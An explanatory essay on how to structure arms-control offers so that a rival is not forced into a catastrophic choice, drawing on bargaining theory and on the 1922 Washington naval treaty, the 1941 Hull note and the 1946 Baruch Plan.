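# How to structure arms-control and capability-race offers so that no side is forced into a catastrophic choice

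## What an offer does to the side that receives it

Arms control is bargaining between rivals over limits on weapons, or on technologies that could become weapons. An offer affects which choices the other side can safely make, and a badly designed one can make war look like the better option. The same problem arises in a capability race, in which each side speeds up its work on a powerful technology because it fears what a rival could do by getting there first. People describe the development of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day, as such a race because the leading companies, and officials in the United States and China, worry that whoever falls behind may be unable to catch up.

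Two invented states, Arden and Brask, each have laboratories working on a new missile, and Arden is ahead. Arden's envoy tells Brask to dismantle its laboratories within thirty days, or Arden will bomb them. Brask's foreign minister asks what Arden will do about its own missile. The envoy says Arden will do nothing, and that its missile is not under discussion. When the minister asks what would keep Arden from making a second demand once the laboratories are gone, the envoy answers that Brask will have to trust Arden.

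If Brask accepts, it gives up the one thing that might have made Arden hesitate next time. If it refuses, the bombers come in a month. If it plays for time, Arden gets closer to completing its missile every day, and Brask will be in a weaker position at the end of the month. Brask faces a forced catastrophic choice, a position in which accepting, refusing and waiting all look disastrous to the side that must choose. Even if Arden honestly intends to leave a disarmed Brask alone, Brask still faces this choice unless it has some reason to believe Arden.

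Arden's message is an ultimatum, a demand with a deadline and a threatened penalty for refusal. It is also a maximal demand, one for everything Arden wants, with little or no room for a partial settlement. Neither feature is enough to create the trap. If Brask had trusted the envoy's last answer, the thirty-day deadline and total dismantlement might have been painful but bearable.

### The bargain that both sides should prefer

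War would be costly for Arden too, which makes the scene puzzling. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) models this puzzle. It places the possible outcomes of a dispute on a line from 0 to 1, where state A prefers outcomes near 1 and state B prefers outcomes near 0. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything, but fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B whoever wins. For states that are neutral about risk, war is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A therefore prefers any settlement above p − c_A to war, and B prefers any settlement below p + c_B. The settlements that both sides prefer to war form the bargaining range, whose width is c_A + c_B, the combined cost of fighting.

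In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each player ($50 in expected winnings minus the $20), so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight.

Optimism can eliminate the range of divisions that both players would accept. If each player is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. If each puts its own chances at 60 percent, each holds out for $40, which leaves $20 to bargain over. At 70 percent, each holds out for $50, which leaves nothing to bargain over.

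Fearon argues that talking often fails to fix this because leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that a rival does not, and they gain by exaggerating. A similar problem can keep states from opening talks at all. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that officials in Washington, Moscow or Beijing who seem too eager for arms control invite the other side to demand concessions on other issues, such as Ukraine. So a government that would gain from mutual limits may still hesitate to propose them first.

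Erik Gartzke's reply to Fearon, *War Is in the Error Term*, accepts that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but argues that they are not sufficient, and compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The same caution applies to lessons from historical cases, since a single refusal does not show that an offer was bound to fail, nor does a single acceptance show that its terms were good.

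### Promises that will not keep

Brask's main trouble is a commitment problem: a bargain both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Even if both governments knew each other's strength exactly, Arden would still have to promise not to exploit a disarmed Brask, and it would have less reason to keep that promise after the laboratories were gone. The textbook case is preventive war. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a rising state that would gladly guarantee its future good behavior to a declining state that would gladly accept. Both know the guarantee won't bind the rising state once it is dominant, so the declining state may fight now.

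*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives commitment an even larger role than Fearon did. Powell argues that a bargaining range exists even when the thing in dispute cannot be divided, such as a throne, because fighting is costly. The states lack a way to bind themselves to a point inside that range. Fearon had allowed that the range might be missing in such cases, though he doubted that this explained many wars. Powell traces preventive wars, first-strike attacks, and conflicts over anything that affects future bargaining power, like the Golan Heights in 1967, to a large and rapid shift in power. In the last kind of conflict, a state that gives way is weaker in the next round and can expect further demands.

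Weapons are a clear example, because a state that trades away its missiles gives up what would have protected it if the deal failed. Trading away territory may also weaken a state militarily, but only as a side effect of losing the land.

Powell describes another route to war, which bears on waiting, the third option in Brask's choice. Deterring a rival indefinitely costs money every year, so an endless race can be ruinous even if no war follows. If the long-run cost of deterrence exceeds the expected cost of a war that would remove the threat, a state may prefer the war, even though neither side has misjudged the other.

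Some refusals come from a correct reading of the other side, and redrafting the offer would not change them. Powell finds an example in the 1930s, when Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Germany while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. As Britain learned more, war became more likely, because it learned that it was unwilling to grant what would satisfy him. If uncertainty had been the only problem, more knowledge should have brought a deal closer.

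### Deterring and compelling

Arden wants Brask to act, which is harder to achieve with threats than keeping Brask from acting. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterring from compelling in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Deterring keeps a rival from starting something, as when one side lays a minefield and waits, hoping nothing happens. Compelling makes a rival act or stop what it is already doing, and usually requires the threatening side to move first. In Schelling's example, a driver who parks across a road leaves the next driver to decide whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car moved has to approach so fast that only the parked driver can still prevent the crash.

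A demand for action needs a deadline, unlike a minefield, and the deadline is hard to choose. "Too little time, and compliance becomes impossible; too much time, and compliance becomes unnecessary," Schelling wrote. The timing of the punishment must also allow for compliance. It is no use threatening to bomb next Thursday over a withdrawal that nobody could finish before next month. Some demands, such as never rebuilding a laboratory, have no finishing date. For these, Schelling says, the threatening side needs a pledge or a hostage, or else a threat that it can resume. To Brask, a threat that Arden can resume whenever it likes is the second demand that the minister asked about.

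A demand to "go back" is also less clear than a demand to "stop where you are," because it doesn't specify how far back to go.

Pressure can also build slowly, so that the target never faces a single moment when it must submit or suffer. In June 1945 French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against American wishes, and France said it would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it left the valley. The French depended on those supplies, and Schelling reports that the message worked. This dispute between allies is weak evidence about enemies, but it shows how gradual pressure can be designed. The cutoff hurt no one on the first day, and France could end it at any time by leaving.

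Complying with a demand can also make a state lose face. A state deterred by a threat can say that it never meant to attack, and nobody can prove otherwise, but everyone can see a state dismantle something on a rival's deadline. Schelling considered the American naval base at Guantánamo after Cuba cut off its water. Leaving then would have been a conspicuous act of submission. If an earthquake had dried up the same water supply, the Americans could have judged the base too expensive and given it up without embarrassment. He saw the same effect in the bombing of North Vietnam, which could make Hanoi keener to reduce its support for the Vietcong but also more embarrassed to be seen doing so.

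### Two meanings of "conditional"

People call an offer conditional in two senses, which are easy to confuse because both use the word "if." *Credible Commitments* treats both threats and promises as conditional moves. A threat is a pledge to impose costs if the opponent acts against one's wishes, and a promise is a pledge to provide benefits if the opponent goes along.

"We stop if you stop" is a conditional offer, in which the proposer promises to act, or to hold back, only if the other side does something specified in return. Arden would have made such an offer if it had proposed to freeze its own missile while Brask froze its program. "Stop, or we bomb; if you stop, we won't" is a threat that lapses if the other side complies. Under it, Brask changes its behavior while Arden goes on building. The government making the threat can truthfully call its demand conditional, but the government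 receiving it can also truthfully complain that it gets nothing in return except not being bombed.

Reciprocal restraint fails when one side fears being the only one to stop. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains this with a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag and all eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, yet each will stay at his post only if he expects the rest to stay. In the harsher prisoner's dilemma, each player would gain by cheating a partner who cooperates, so wanting the same outcome is not enough. In a single round, cheating is the only rational move. When the rounds continue indefinitely, each player would willingly give up the power to cheat if the others did too.

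Jervis argues that what states do in these situations depends mainly on how badly they would be hurt if they cooperated and the other side cheated. States that can survive being cheated can wait and see, but states that think they cannot survive it will not wait. He illustrates the difference with the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program believed that the United States could stay safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters believed that "if we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Anyone who took the supporters' view would have found it very hard to accept a mutual halt with imperfect verification.

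The terms of an agreement can change how much a side loses if it is cheated. Jervis discusses a proposed guarantee that white Rhodesians who left the country would receive fair payment for their property. He thought it would make them more likely to stay, because they would not need to rush to be among the first out. An arms agreement that cuts weapons in small steps works the same way, because a side that discovers cheating after the first step has not yet lost much.

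Sometimes a side does not consider mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum recommended building after comparing what would happen if Britain alone built, if Russia alone built, and if both did, but it omitted the case in which neither built.

A threat that lapses on compliance fails for a different reason, which is that the target doubts it will lapse. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, insists that a threat works only with an assurance, stated or implied, that a side which complies will not be punished anyway. Without that assurance, the target has no choice to make. The assurance need not be friendly. Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes "if you comply, I will not harm you" from the general reassurance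 that one means no harm at all, which a state can hardly give while threatening another. The threatening state has to convince the target that it will carry out the threat if the target refuses and will not if the target complies.

### When a target accepts: a worked illustration

A little arithmetic shows how these considerations pull against each other. The rule below is this reference's own illustration, not a result from the literature. Let d be the cost of the terms to the target, f the loss of face, and H the harm that the other side threatens. Let r be the chance, as the target sees it, of punishment after refusal, and v the chance of punishment despite compliance. Accepting then costs d + f + vH and refusing costs rH, so the target accepts if

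d + f ≤ (r − v)H.

Suppose that for Brask d is 20, f is 10 and H is 100.

| r | v | d + f | (r − v)H | Cost of accepting | Cost of refusing | Brask's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 30 | 80 | 40 | 90 | accepts |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 90 | refuses |
| 1.0 | 0.85 | 30 | 15 | 115 | 100 | refuses |

The terms and the threatened harm are the same in every row. In the top row, Brask mostly trusts Arden to keep its word, so it gives in. In the middle row, Brask expects a 70% chance of being bombed even if it complies. Complying and refusing then both carry an expected loss about as large as the bombing itself, and refusing is slightly less bad. This is the forced catastrophic choice, except that the rule doesn't treat waiting as a separate option.

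In the bottom row, Arden tries to fix the problem by looking tougher. It moves its bombers to the border and its president swears on television to use them, so Brask is now certain that refusal means war. But the display also makes Brask more inclined to believe that Arden has already decided to attack. The chance of punishment after refusal rises by 0.1, the chance of punishment despite compliance rises by 0.15, and refusing now scores 15 higher than complying instead of 10. Since Arden can only guess at these numbers, the wider margin makes refusal even more likely. The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma in *When Do Threats Work?* (2025).

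Other changes would have helped Arden more. With r at 0.9, Brask accepts whenever v is 0.6 or lower. If v stays at 0.7 but Arden spares Brask the humiliation entirely, both sides of the inequality come to 20, which is just enough for Brask to accept. Arden could also double the threatened harm to 200, and Brask would then accept because the two sides would be 30 and 40. But Brask's expected loss would be 170 if it accepted and 180 if it refused, so it would comply while still expecting an attack and would have little reason to stay disarmed. If v is as high as r, no amount of threatened harm will make Brask accept.

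Threats often fail in practice. Pauly cites counts in which American threats succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the method, and another in which stronger states got what they demanded in only 36 percent of cases. He puts much of the blame on missing assurances. Todd Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* argues instead that power tempts states to demand more, and that bigger demands are likelier to fail. In terms of the rule, Pauly's explanation is a high v, while Sechser's is a high d. Distinguishing between them requires evidence about what a particular target believed when it answered, which overall success rates don't provide.

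The rule also assumes that everyone knows the numbers, which proposers never do. In 1939 Stalin demanded a naval base, several islands and a new border from Finland in order to protect Leningrad. His negotiators kept pointing at a map and asking whether the Finns might give up this island or that one, hoping to find out how much Finland would concede. The Finns saw what they were doing and refused to cooperate. Stalin moderated his demands several times but held out for most of them, and at the end of November he attacked. Finland finally ceded more territory than he had first asked for, and the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Sechser thinks each side pushed too hard. In Powell's general account of this gamble, offering more makes a refusal less likely but leaves the proposer with less if the offer is accepted, so the best available offer usually carries some risk of war.

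The proposer's losses from backing down are also missing. These losses can keep a government committed to a threat it no longer wants to carry out.

The last omission goes back to the commitment problem. The rule treats v as a fixed number that Brask can estimate before it answers, but Brask's answer changes v. The laboratories help keep Arden cautious, so Brask should consider how likely a later attack will be once it has dismantled them.

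## Japan's two choices: the naval limits of 1922 and the American demands of 1941

The United States twice asked Japan to give up something its armed forces valued. In February 1922 Japan agreed to a smaller fleet than its navy wanted. On 26 November 1941 it received terms that included leaving China and Indochina, and eleven days later it attacked Pearl Harbor.

### Hughes's opening offer

The first offer came on 12 November 1921, when Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a naval conference in Washington. Two earlier conferences at The Hague had produced only resolutions calling for further study. Hughes told the delegates that the time for resolutions had passed, and he named the ships that each navy should destroy. His speech is printed with President Harding's in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*.

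He began by offering to scrap 15 American capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers, the largest warships of the day) that were under construction and had already cost more than $330 million, along with older battleships totaling 227,740 tons. He then proposed that Britain give up 583,375 tons and Japan 448,928, and that nobody build a new capital ship for at least ten years.

Hughes made the first offer, but it was conditional. The United States would scrap its ships "if this plan is accepted," and Hughes said that no naval power should be expected to make such sacrifices alone. The final treaty kept to that principle, so no government had to destroy its fleet and then hope that the others would follow. *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, gave each navy six months from the treaty's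 entry into force to make its condemned ships unfit for combat, and eighteen months to finish scrapping them.

By naming American ships first, Hughes showed Japan what it would gain. He offered to scrap the 15 unfinished ships that would have left Japan further behind. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of the Japanese delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, recognized that mutual cuts could favor Japan because they would make the American fleet less of a threat. The consequences of refusing were also clear. Hughes warned that if construction continued, other countries would build ships to rival the new ones, and the race would last as long as anyone could afford it. He set no deadline and threatened no punishment, and he needed neither because the shipyards were already at work.

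### The argument over sixty percent

The treaty capped the capital ships each navy could eventually hold at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 tons for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan's naval planners wanted 70 percent of the American limit, or 367,500 tons. The dispute was therefore over 52,500 tons, equal to one and a half ships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

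According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921), Hughes told the French ambassador that naval experts had found no important difference in the two sides' figures. The two sides disagreed about whether to count ships still under construction. Hughes insisted on counting them because they were a large part of what the United States was giving up, and it would otherwise get no credit for scrapping them.

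Katō had left himself some room to negotiate. According to a press statement quoted in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he asked for "slightly greater than 60 percent" in general tonnage and something closer to equality in purely defensive vessels. Hughes told his ambassador in Tokyo to do his utmost to keep Japan from insisting on a change in the ratio.

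On 2 December Katō met Hughes and Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation. An American diplomat later found the minutes in the conference records and read from them at a 1936 meeting, which Pell recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Katō said he still believed Japan was entitled to 70 percent but did not want to argue the technical case because he thought it would lead nowhere. If he accepted 60 percent, he asked, "by what arguments could he justify it to his own people?" He asked Hughes and Balfour for suggestions.

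He was asking for a way to accept terms without appearing to have surrendered, and he told his counterparts three things that would help. The first was a four-power agreement on the Pacific, which was already under discussion. The second was a halt to new fortifications on Pacific islands, since reports of American building there caused alarm in Japan. The third concerned the battleship *Mutsu*.

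### What Japan got for accepting less

The American plan had listed Japan's *Mutsu* for scrapping as launched but unfinished. Katō replied that the ship had steamed 500 miles under her own power and had joined the navy two days earlier. He said scrapping her would be very unwelcome to the Japanese public.

Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up an older battleship, the *Settsu*, so it still had ten capital ships. But the *Mutsu* was much better than the *Settsu*, and the other powers wanted compensation. According to an official statement carried in the Press Association's *Smaller Navies*, Japan would now have two ships designed after the Battle of Jutland in 1916. The United States would therefore finish two modern battleships that were about 90 percent complete and scrap two old ones. Britain, which had only one post-Jutland ship, got permission to build two and would scrap four older ships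 when the new ones were ready.

The compromise preserved the ratio by giving all three navies something. Katō could go home without having destroyed a warship that had just entered service. The American fleet rose from 500,650 tons in the original plan to 525,850, and Britain could lay down new battleships, although Hughes had wanted a complete building holiday. These concessions made the treaty slightly worse at limiting arms.

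The fortification freeze mattered more to Japan's security. Under Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new bases or fortifications in certain Pacific territories, or to expand existing ship repair and maintenance facilities there. The article covered Guam and the Philippines on the American side, Hong Kong on the British side, and Formosa (now Taiwan), the Pescadores and several other island groups on the Japanese side. Katō had also asked for Hawaii to be included, but it was not.

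A fleet that crosses an ocean needs somewhere to refuel and repair at the far end. Without strong American bases in the western Pacific, a Japanese fleet of 60 percent was safer near home than it would have been with them. The freeze on bases therefore partly made up for the missing 10 percent. It also gave Japan an assurance that was easier to check than a promise not to attack, because Japan could see whether anyone was building a dry dock on Guam.

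Hughes first suggested, as a purely personal idea, that the United States or Japan could fortify its islands if it gave notice, and the other could then cancel the whole naval agreement and build ships. He later said that the United States might consider a freeze on fortifications, but only if Japan also accepted the naval proposal and the four-power agreement, and all the parties took on the same restriction.

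The United States may have given up little by making this concession. At the 1936 meeting, an American general called the Philippines indefensible, and an admiral pointed out that the United States had held the islands for 38 years without fortifying them. If American officers took the same view in 1921, Hughes made an unusually good trade, because he gave up bases his government was unlikely to build and Japan highly valued their absence. However, the officials of 1936 had a motive for calling the freeze a concession, since they were preparing to refuse a British proposal to renew it.

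American codebreakers were also reading Japanese cables in 1921. The minutes do not show how much this helped Hughes hold firm at 60 percent, but a negotiator who can read the other side's instructions has less need to guess how far it will concede. The design of the offer should therefore not get all the credit for the result.

### Limits that each side could check alone

The treaty had no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this helps explain why the powers could agree on capital ships and on so little else between the wars. An arms agreement has to reveal enough for each side to catch cheating, but inspections that reveal more can expose weaknesses a rival could exploit. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the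 defenses of the Philippines.

Spies and newspapers could monitor battleship construction because shipyards built the ships in the open over several years. Aircraft production was much harder to monitor, since a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Hughes's proposal had left naval aircraft unlimited for a similar reason.

Coe and Vaynman's model states when a deal can hold without inspections. Let λ be the chance that a cheating state completes its new weapons in a given period, and τ the chance that its rival detects an unfinished effort by its own means. G is what the cheater gains by becoming armed, k is the cost of trying, and S is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. Leaving out the model's discount for future payoffs, the deal can hold if

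[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the most that the cheater can expect to lose. A cheater loses its share of the benefits if it is caught or if it succeeds, because success would be obvious. The right side is the temptation to cheat. In an invented example, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. For a battleship, which is slow to build and easy to see, λ is 0.05 and τ is 0.8. The expected loss is 16.2 and the temptation is 3, so the deal holds. For bombers built in civilian factories, λ is 0.5 and τ is 0.1. The expected loss falls to 11, the temptation rises to 48, and the deal fails.

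The negotiators also dropped the parts of the plan they could not settle. Hughes had proposed total tonnage limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, all in the 5:5:3 ratio, but the treaty contains none of these. It limits the size and guns of individual cruisers but not how many a country may build, so competition could continue in smaller ships. Hughes had asked for a great deal, but his proposal left room for this partial settlement.

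### The two-year notice

Article XXIII set out when and how a country could lawfully leave the treaty. The treaty would run until 31 December 1936 and then continue unless a country gave two years' notice. One country's notice would end the treaty for all five, and they had to meet within a year of it. The departing country did not have to give a reason (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Another article provided for a conference after eight years to consider how new technology had affected the limits.

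Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the treaty, two days before the deadline for ending it at the close of 1936. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito wrote that his government wanted to end the ratio system altogether. Japan had invited the other powers to give notice jointly so that it would not have to leave alone, but none had agreed. Saito denied that Japan meant to enlarge its navy and said that it would seek a new and fairer treaty.

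The American reply was mild. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) expressed regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. He added that disarmament had to rest on voluntary agreements.

The notice clause gave the other navies a response window, the time a party has to act after another begins to move beyond the limits. Two years' notice was useful because a battleship took several years to build. The other governments could plan new ships before Japan was legally free to exceed its quota, and none had to decide within days whether a Japanese shipyard was preparing for war.

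Neither the clause nor the prospect of losing what it had gained in 1922 could make Japan want to stay. After Japan left the follow-up naval conference, Britain suggested renewing the fortification freeze as a separate agreement, and the Americans believed Japan wanted this too. Norman Davis, who chaired the 1936 meeting, answered that the freeze had been "merely a link in a chain" that Japan had broken. He would not let Japan keep its compensation after it had withdrawn what it gave in exchange. Japan had been willing to risk that loss to escape the ratio.

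### The terms of November 1941

By the autumn of 1941 Japan had troops in China and French Indochina. The United States froze Japanese funds in July, and an oil cutoff followed. On 26 November Secretary of State Hull handed Japan's ambassador, Nomura, and his fellow envoy Kurusu the document now called the Hull note.

Although many people call the note an ultimatum, it was not one by the definition used so far, because it set no deadline and threatened no penalty. The text in The World and Japan Database, *Hull Note* (1941), is headed "tentative and without commitment." The note was also not an unconditional demand. If Japan agreed, the United States would release the frozen funds, negotiate a trade agreement, keep raw silk free of duty, and fund half of a plan to stabilize the dollar-yen exchange rate. Both countries would give up their special legal rights in China.

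In his note, Hull asked for much more than one and a half battleships. Japan would withdraw all military, naval, air and police forces from China and Indochina. It would support no Chinese government except the one at Chungking, which it was fighting. It would also agree not to interpret any treaty with another country in a way that conflicted with peace in the Pacific, a clause relevant to its alliance with Germany and Italy. The demands on China were close to maximal, since the note offered no partial withdrawal and no period in which some troops could stay.

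The note was vague about the details a government would most want when deciding whether to accept. It gave no timetable for the withdrawal and left unclear whether the United States would release the funds when Japan agreed, when the first troops left, or when the last ones did. It also did not define "China", leaving open whether Japan had to leave Manchuria, where it had set up a client state in 1932. Schelling's complaint that a demand to "go back" does not specify how far applies here almost word for word.

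The note's assurances were weak too. Its main promise of security was a non-aggression pact, which the two governments would only "endeavor to conclude." The pact also needed the agreement of five other governments, one of which was at war with Japan. The note never mentioned oil, so a reader in Tokyo would have had to infer that a trade agreement and access to Japan's own funds might let it buy oil again.

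Hull presented the document as a step in a continuing negotiation. In his accompanying statement, reproduced in the USC US-China Institute's *Outline of Proposed Basis for Agreement Between the United States and Japan* (1941), he called the plan an effort to bridge the gap between an American draft of June and a Japanese draft of September. The plan was meant to settle the whole Pacific, while Japan had proposed only a *modus vivendi*, a temporary arrangement that would hold while the larger dispute went on. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum Regarding a Conversation Between the Secretary of State, the Japanese Ambassador* (1941), Kurusu, who had been expecting something else, asked whether this was the reply to Japan's proposal. Hull said that he had to treat the proposal as he did because there was so much turmoil and confusion among the public in both countries.

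### How a shrinking stock sets a deadline

A country that cannot replace its fuel has little time to negotiate a comprehensive plan. Suppose Brask, the weaker of the two invented states, imports all its oil, and Arden cuts off the supply. Brask has 24 units in storage and uses one a month. Its admirals think they need 15 units to fight a war to seize an oil field.

On the day of the cutoff, Brask has nine more units of fuel than its admirals say they need. After nine months it will fall below that amount, and war will stop being an option even though the tanks are more than half full. If the navy needs three months to prepare, the government has to give the order by the end of the sixth month. Arden may not know about this date. It may believe that it is applying patient pressure with no deadline, while Brask's admirals tell the cabinet each week how much time is left.

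The date alone does not make Brask fight. It could let the date pass and live with Arden's terms. What changes is the value of waiting. Let D be what an acceptable settlement is worth to Brask, W the value of going to war now, W′ the value of going to war a month later, and q the chance that another month of talks produces the settlement. If Brask will fight when the talks fail, waiting is the better choice only when

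q(D − W′) > W − W′.

The left side is what Brask may gain from another month, and the right side is what it loses by starting the war later. Suppose D is 60. Early on, war is worth 40 now and 36 next month, so Brask should wait if it sees more than a one-in-six chance of a deal. Near the end, war is worth 40 now but only 20 next month, so Brask should wait only if it sees a better than even chance. The same hopeful report from an envoy could therefore lead the cabinet to keep talking early on but to attack near the end.

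Brask's naval preparations make things worse, because Arden sees ships moving and takes the talks less seriously, which lowers q. If Arden responds by strengthening its own forces, W′ falls as well. Each government can then cite the other's actions as proof that talking is useless.

Truman's supply cutoff in the Aosta Valley was also gradual pressure, but France could end it just by leaving one valley. Gradual pressure gives a target time to comply, which helps only if the target finds the terms tolerable. Otherwise, the target will use that time to prepare to fight.

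A small temporary deal could relieve the time pressure on Brask. If Arden sold Brask one unit a month, the stock would stay at its current level and the last safe date would stop approaching. Brask's reserve would not grow, so Arden would have less reason to object that it was fueling a future enemy. Both sides could then spend a year on the larger dispute without the delay hurting Brask. This makes a *modus vivendi* worth having even if it settles nothing. A comprehensive proposal can't replace it, however generous the final terms, unless some relief arrives before the talks end.

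### Did the Hull note force the war?

Japan's position in 1941 resembled Brask's in outline: an embargo, a shrinking stock, and a failed request for a temporary deal. Fitting the model more closely to Japan would require figures for its reserves, its monthly use, and the amount its navy expected to burn in a war. Neither the note nor the American record of its delivery contains these figures, so the two documents aren't enough to date Japan's deadline.

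The claim that Hull's note of 26 November 1941 forced the war assumes that Japan would have held back if he had offered something milder. Japan's leaders had already made decisions about war and diplomacy in September and early November, and a fleet bound for Hawaii had to sail well before it could attack. If those decisions had set a date for war that only an interim deal could cancel, the note did not start Japan's move toward war, though it may have removed a last chance to avoid it. If ministers had already stopped expecting any deal, even a generous reply would probably have changed little. If they were still undecided, the note's contents could have settled the matter.

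Deciding between these possibilities requires the Japanese records of those meetings, the fleet's sailing date, and any orders to recall it. Japan's earlier offers and the interim draft that Washington prepared and then shelved also matter, because they bear on whether a smaller bargain was available. The American documents alone do not prove either the charge that the note forced the war or the usual defense that it came too late to matter.

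The text does support the narrower criticism that the Hull note gave very little help to anyone in Tokyo who wanted to reopen the question, even if Japan's leaders had already made up their minds. It made very large demands of a government under an embargo, with no timetable and no immediate relief. In 1922, Katō had been able to take home a battleship and a freeze on American bases. A minister who argued for the Hull note would have had to defend a complete withdrawal from China in exchange for trade talks and the release of Japan's own frozen funds.

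### Why the two episodes are not an experiment

Too much else changed between 1922 and 1941 to conclude that Japan accepted the first offer because it was well designed and rejected the second because it was badly designed.

The conference of 1921 met just after a world war, when the public in several countries wanted relief from the cost of arms. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) describes the popular reaction against armaments that usually follows a great war. In 1941 Japan was in the middle of a war, and Hull was asking it to give up territory that its soldiers had died to take. Withdrawal would have implied to their families that they had died for nothing, a harder loss to accept than the money wasted by scrapping unfinished battleships.

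The decision-makers also differed. In 1921 Japan's chief delegate was the navy minister himself, who could bargain over ships and then defend the result to his own officers. In 1941 Nomura and Kurusu had to send Hull's note home for others to decide on. Wright (2021) treats the end of the naval treaties as a sign that the military was gaining influence over the Japanese government and that Japan was moving away from the cooperative diplomacy associated with Shidehara Kijūrō, who had signed the Washington treaty for Japan. A cabinet of the earlier kind might have answered the Hull note differently, although it might never have sent an army into Indochina.

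The two episodes were connected. Davis complained in 1936 that the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific in return for a pledge of political stability, and had got extreme instability instead. Americans who agreed had reason to distrust another limited bargain with Japan, while Japanese officials who resented the ratio had reason to distrust another American plan for peace in the Pacific.

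The naval treaty is the best evidence that the terms alone don't explain Japan's choices. Japan signed it under one government in 1922 and renounced it under another in 1934, though the text, including the ratio, the fortification freeze and the *Mutsu* provision, had not changed.

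## The Baruch Plan of 1946: who disarms first, and who may inspect

The navies of 1922 all had battleships to scrap, and each could watch the others' shipyards from outside. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and another country might mine uranium and build a bomb plant without anyone abroad noticing. That June, Washington and Moscow proposed, five days apart, to abolish the bomb, but their plans put the steps in opposite orders.

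### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

During the war, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the government's scientific research, predicted that the American and British lead in atomic weapons would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Their argument for international control shaped the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report after Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who led the group of consultants. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted most of it.

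The consultants saw "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied only on inspection and similar police methods, according to a passage quoted by HistoryCentral. They wanted an international agency to run the dangerous activities itself. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, as reproduced by Famous Trials, would leave nations and private companies as much freedom as possible in everything else. Giving the agency sole control of plants that make bomb material would make inspection easier, because a national plant of that kind would be a violation whatever its purpose.

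The plan required the United States to share knowledge that it could not take back if the agreement failed. Oppenheimer and his colleagues warned that sharing any of it, even the theory, could speed up a rival's work on a bomb. Their plan therefore allowed the United States to release information in stages. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee, which had received their report, suggested at least four stages, beginning with what other governments needed to judge whether the plan could work.

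### What Baruch added

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman would not give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. He chose Bernard Baruch, who had advised earlier presidents, to represent the United States at the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch presented the American plan on 14 June in a speech printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the international agency, which he called the Authority, and added two conditions that dominated the later debate.

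Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto punishment of a violator. Baruch wanted them to give up that right where atomic weapons were concerned, because "the bomb does not wait upon debate." His own plan would have shortened the time available to respond. He estimated that another country would need several years to build a bomb from scratch. Once the Authority had plants in several countries, however, a government that seized one might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

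The demand to give up the veto may have done more harm than good. A majority that voted to punish the Soviet Union would still have had to fight it, and a Soviet veto could not have stopped the United States from acting outside the Security Council.

The other condition was that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its full know-how only after a control system was agreed, operating effectively and backed by punishments. *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (Gromyko, 1946) relayed to Moscow in December the recommendations Baruch had drafted for the commission's report. They let the commission itself decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin. The commission had twelve members, and in its vote that month only Poland sided with the Soviet Union.

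### Gromyko's reversed order

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft convention, which the Marxists Internet Archive carries in a Soviet translation. Every party would promise never to use atomic weapons and would stop making them. Within three months of the convention taking effect, each would destroy all its bombs, finished or unfinished, and within six months each would pass laws to punish violators. The draft provided for no inspectors, had no exit clause, and would last indefinitely.

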